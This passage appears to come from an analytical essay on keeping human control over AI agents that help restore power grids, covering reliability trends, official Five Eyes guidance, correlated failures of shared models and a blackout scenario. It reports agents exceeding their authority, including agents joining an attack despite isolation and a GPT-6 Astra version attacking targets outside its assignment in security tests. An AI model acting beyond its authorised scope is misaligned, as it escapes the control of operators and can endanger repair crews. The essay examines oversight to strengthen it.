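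Progress may close the reliability gap. Anthropic says the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If the curve kept its shape, the 80% figure would reach 4 hours and 49 minutes about 14 months after the 50% figure did, and the 99% figure would follow after nearly four years, in 2029, before the prediction expires at the end of 2031. The gap is therefore a good reason for control now but a weaker one for the whole period. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score, so agents may take longer to become reliable in emergencies, where information is missing and other people are acting at the same time.

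### Agents that exceeded their authority

Human error in setting up a test can explain how an agent was able to escape it, but not why the agent did so. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack in the Hugging Face incident, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later found similar behaviour in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

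The institute had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards, and both cases involved security tests, in which breaking into computers is part of the task. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would exceed its authority while restoring a power grid. But the comparison between the two models is a reason not to assume that a more capable agent will follow its instructions more closely.

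OpenAI responded to the incidents by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. It later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

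These delays show that a company can put control ahead of speed when it can see the danger. They don't show that an emergency agency would do the same, since a city without power can't wait as OpenAI did. Restricting one model can also shift work to others. When OpenAI limited where Astra could run, the computing power it assigned to comparable Astra work fell by 59.2% in a week, and increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. An agency that bans one AI agent may find its staff using another that nobody has tested for the job.

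### Official advice on critical infrastructure

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first joint security guidance specifically on AI agents. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) describes critical infrastructure and defence as particular concerns.

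The Five Eyes agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them unrestricted access to critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the agencies as putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until testing methods and standards mature.

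The December 2025 principles cover operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They warn that AI could bypass safety processes. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the principles stress human decision-making and failsafes.

A grid company that followed all this advice would keep people in control, but perhaps only by keeping agents away from the switches entirely. That would support the prediction only very weakly. The advice is also provisional, and the agencies could relax it before 2031 if testing improves.

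### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose five neighbouring grid companies each have an agent that fails in 2% of blackouts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same blackout is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If all five use the same model and it fails in the same situations everywhere, the chance is 2%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, no company has a neighbour with a working agent to help it. In 2025, Spanish operators needed help from neighbouring areas to restore power after several of their own attempts had failed.

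Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and emergency call centres. The customers' equipment had been working normally, and nobody had attacked it.

A shared model can also become unavailable everywhere at once. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a dispute in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was offline and the Trump administration wanted a security weakness fixed before the model returned. He thought the weakness was trivial, but an emergency service that depended on the model would have lost access to it regardless.

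Using several models helps less than it seems to. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. People trained from the same manual share mistakes too, and a developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model on the same day. But that does little to help during the first emergency that reveals the fault. A grid company would therefore need a way to work without the agent, and its operators would have to practise it.

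### One agent in a regional blackout

Suppose a storm has blacked out a region of two million people. The control-room staff are restarting the grid from one hydroelectric station, and they have a general-purpose agent that can read alarms, crew reports and weather data. How much the agent could reasonably do depends on the task.

| Job | Plausible role | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Combine alarms and crew reports into one picture, and point out contradictions | Drills with false and missing reports, counting the errors it misses |
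| Forecasting | Estimate when each power station will be ready and how much power each district will draw | Forecasts recorded in advance during smaller outages |
| Recommending | Propose the next stage of restoration, with alternatives | A physics check of every plan, and drills that compare operators with and without the agent |
| Carrying out an action | Reconnect districts after an operator approves the plan | Tests of whether it stops when conditions change, and a separate program that blocks dangerous commands |

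The first job is the easiest to justify, but a repair worker could still die if the agent wrongly lists a damaged line as disconnected. Crews should therefore continue to test and earth each line themselves, whatever the list shows.

Ordinary storms provide useful practice in forecasting. After a long outage, heaters and refrigerators all start together, so a district can draw far more power than usual when the supply returns. An overload could collapse the small grid that operators have just built. The company can have the agent forecast this surge in every local outage and compare the forecast with meter readings. A regional blackout lasts longer and affects more equipment, so good forecasts in local outages would justify only cautious use of the agent's forecasts in a regional one.

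When software makes recommendations, the people who review them need testing as well as the software. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may have disliked the plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan than about repeated requests to approve single actions. The operators could therefore approve a stage that lists every switch, instead of approving each switch separately. This would still be close human control, provided the agent asked again before departing from the list. Drills with planted mistakes would show whether the operators noticed them.

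To act without approval, the agent would need much stronger evidence, such as 299 drills without a failure, with damaged equipment, false readings and crews in unexpected places. The drills would also have to include cases where exceeding its authority would restore full power faster, for example by using another company's substation. Even if the agent passed, a separate program should refuse to energise any line that a crew has marked as under repair, because reconnecting it could kill someone touching it.

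The blackout could also disable the agent. Telephones failed in Spain in 2025, and a model in a distant data centre is useless if the control room can't reach it. The company would need a copy on its own computers with a backup power supply, or operators who could continue from a paper plan.
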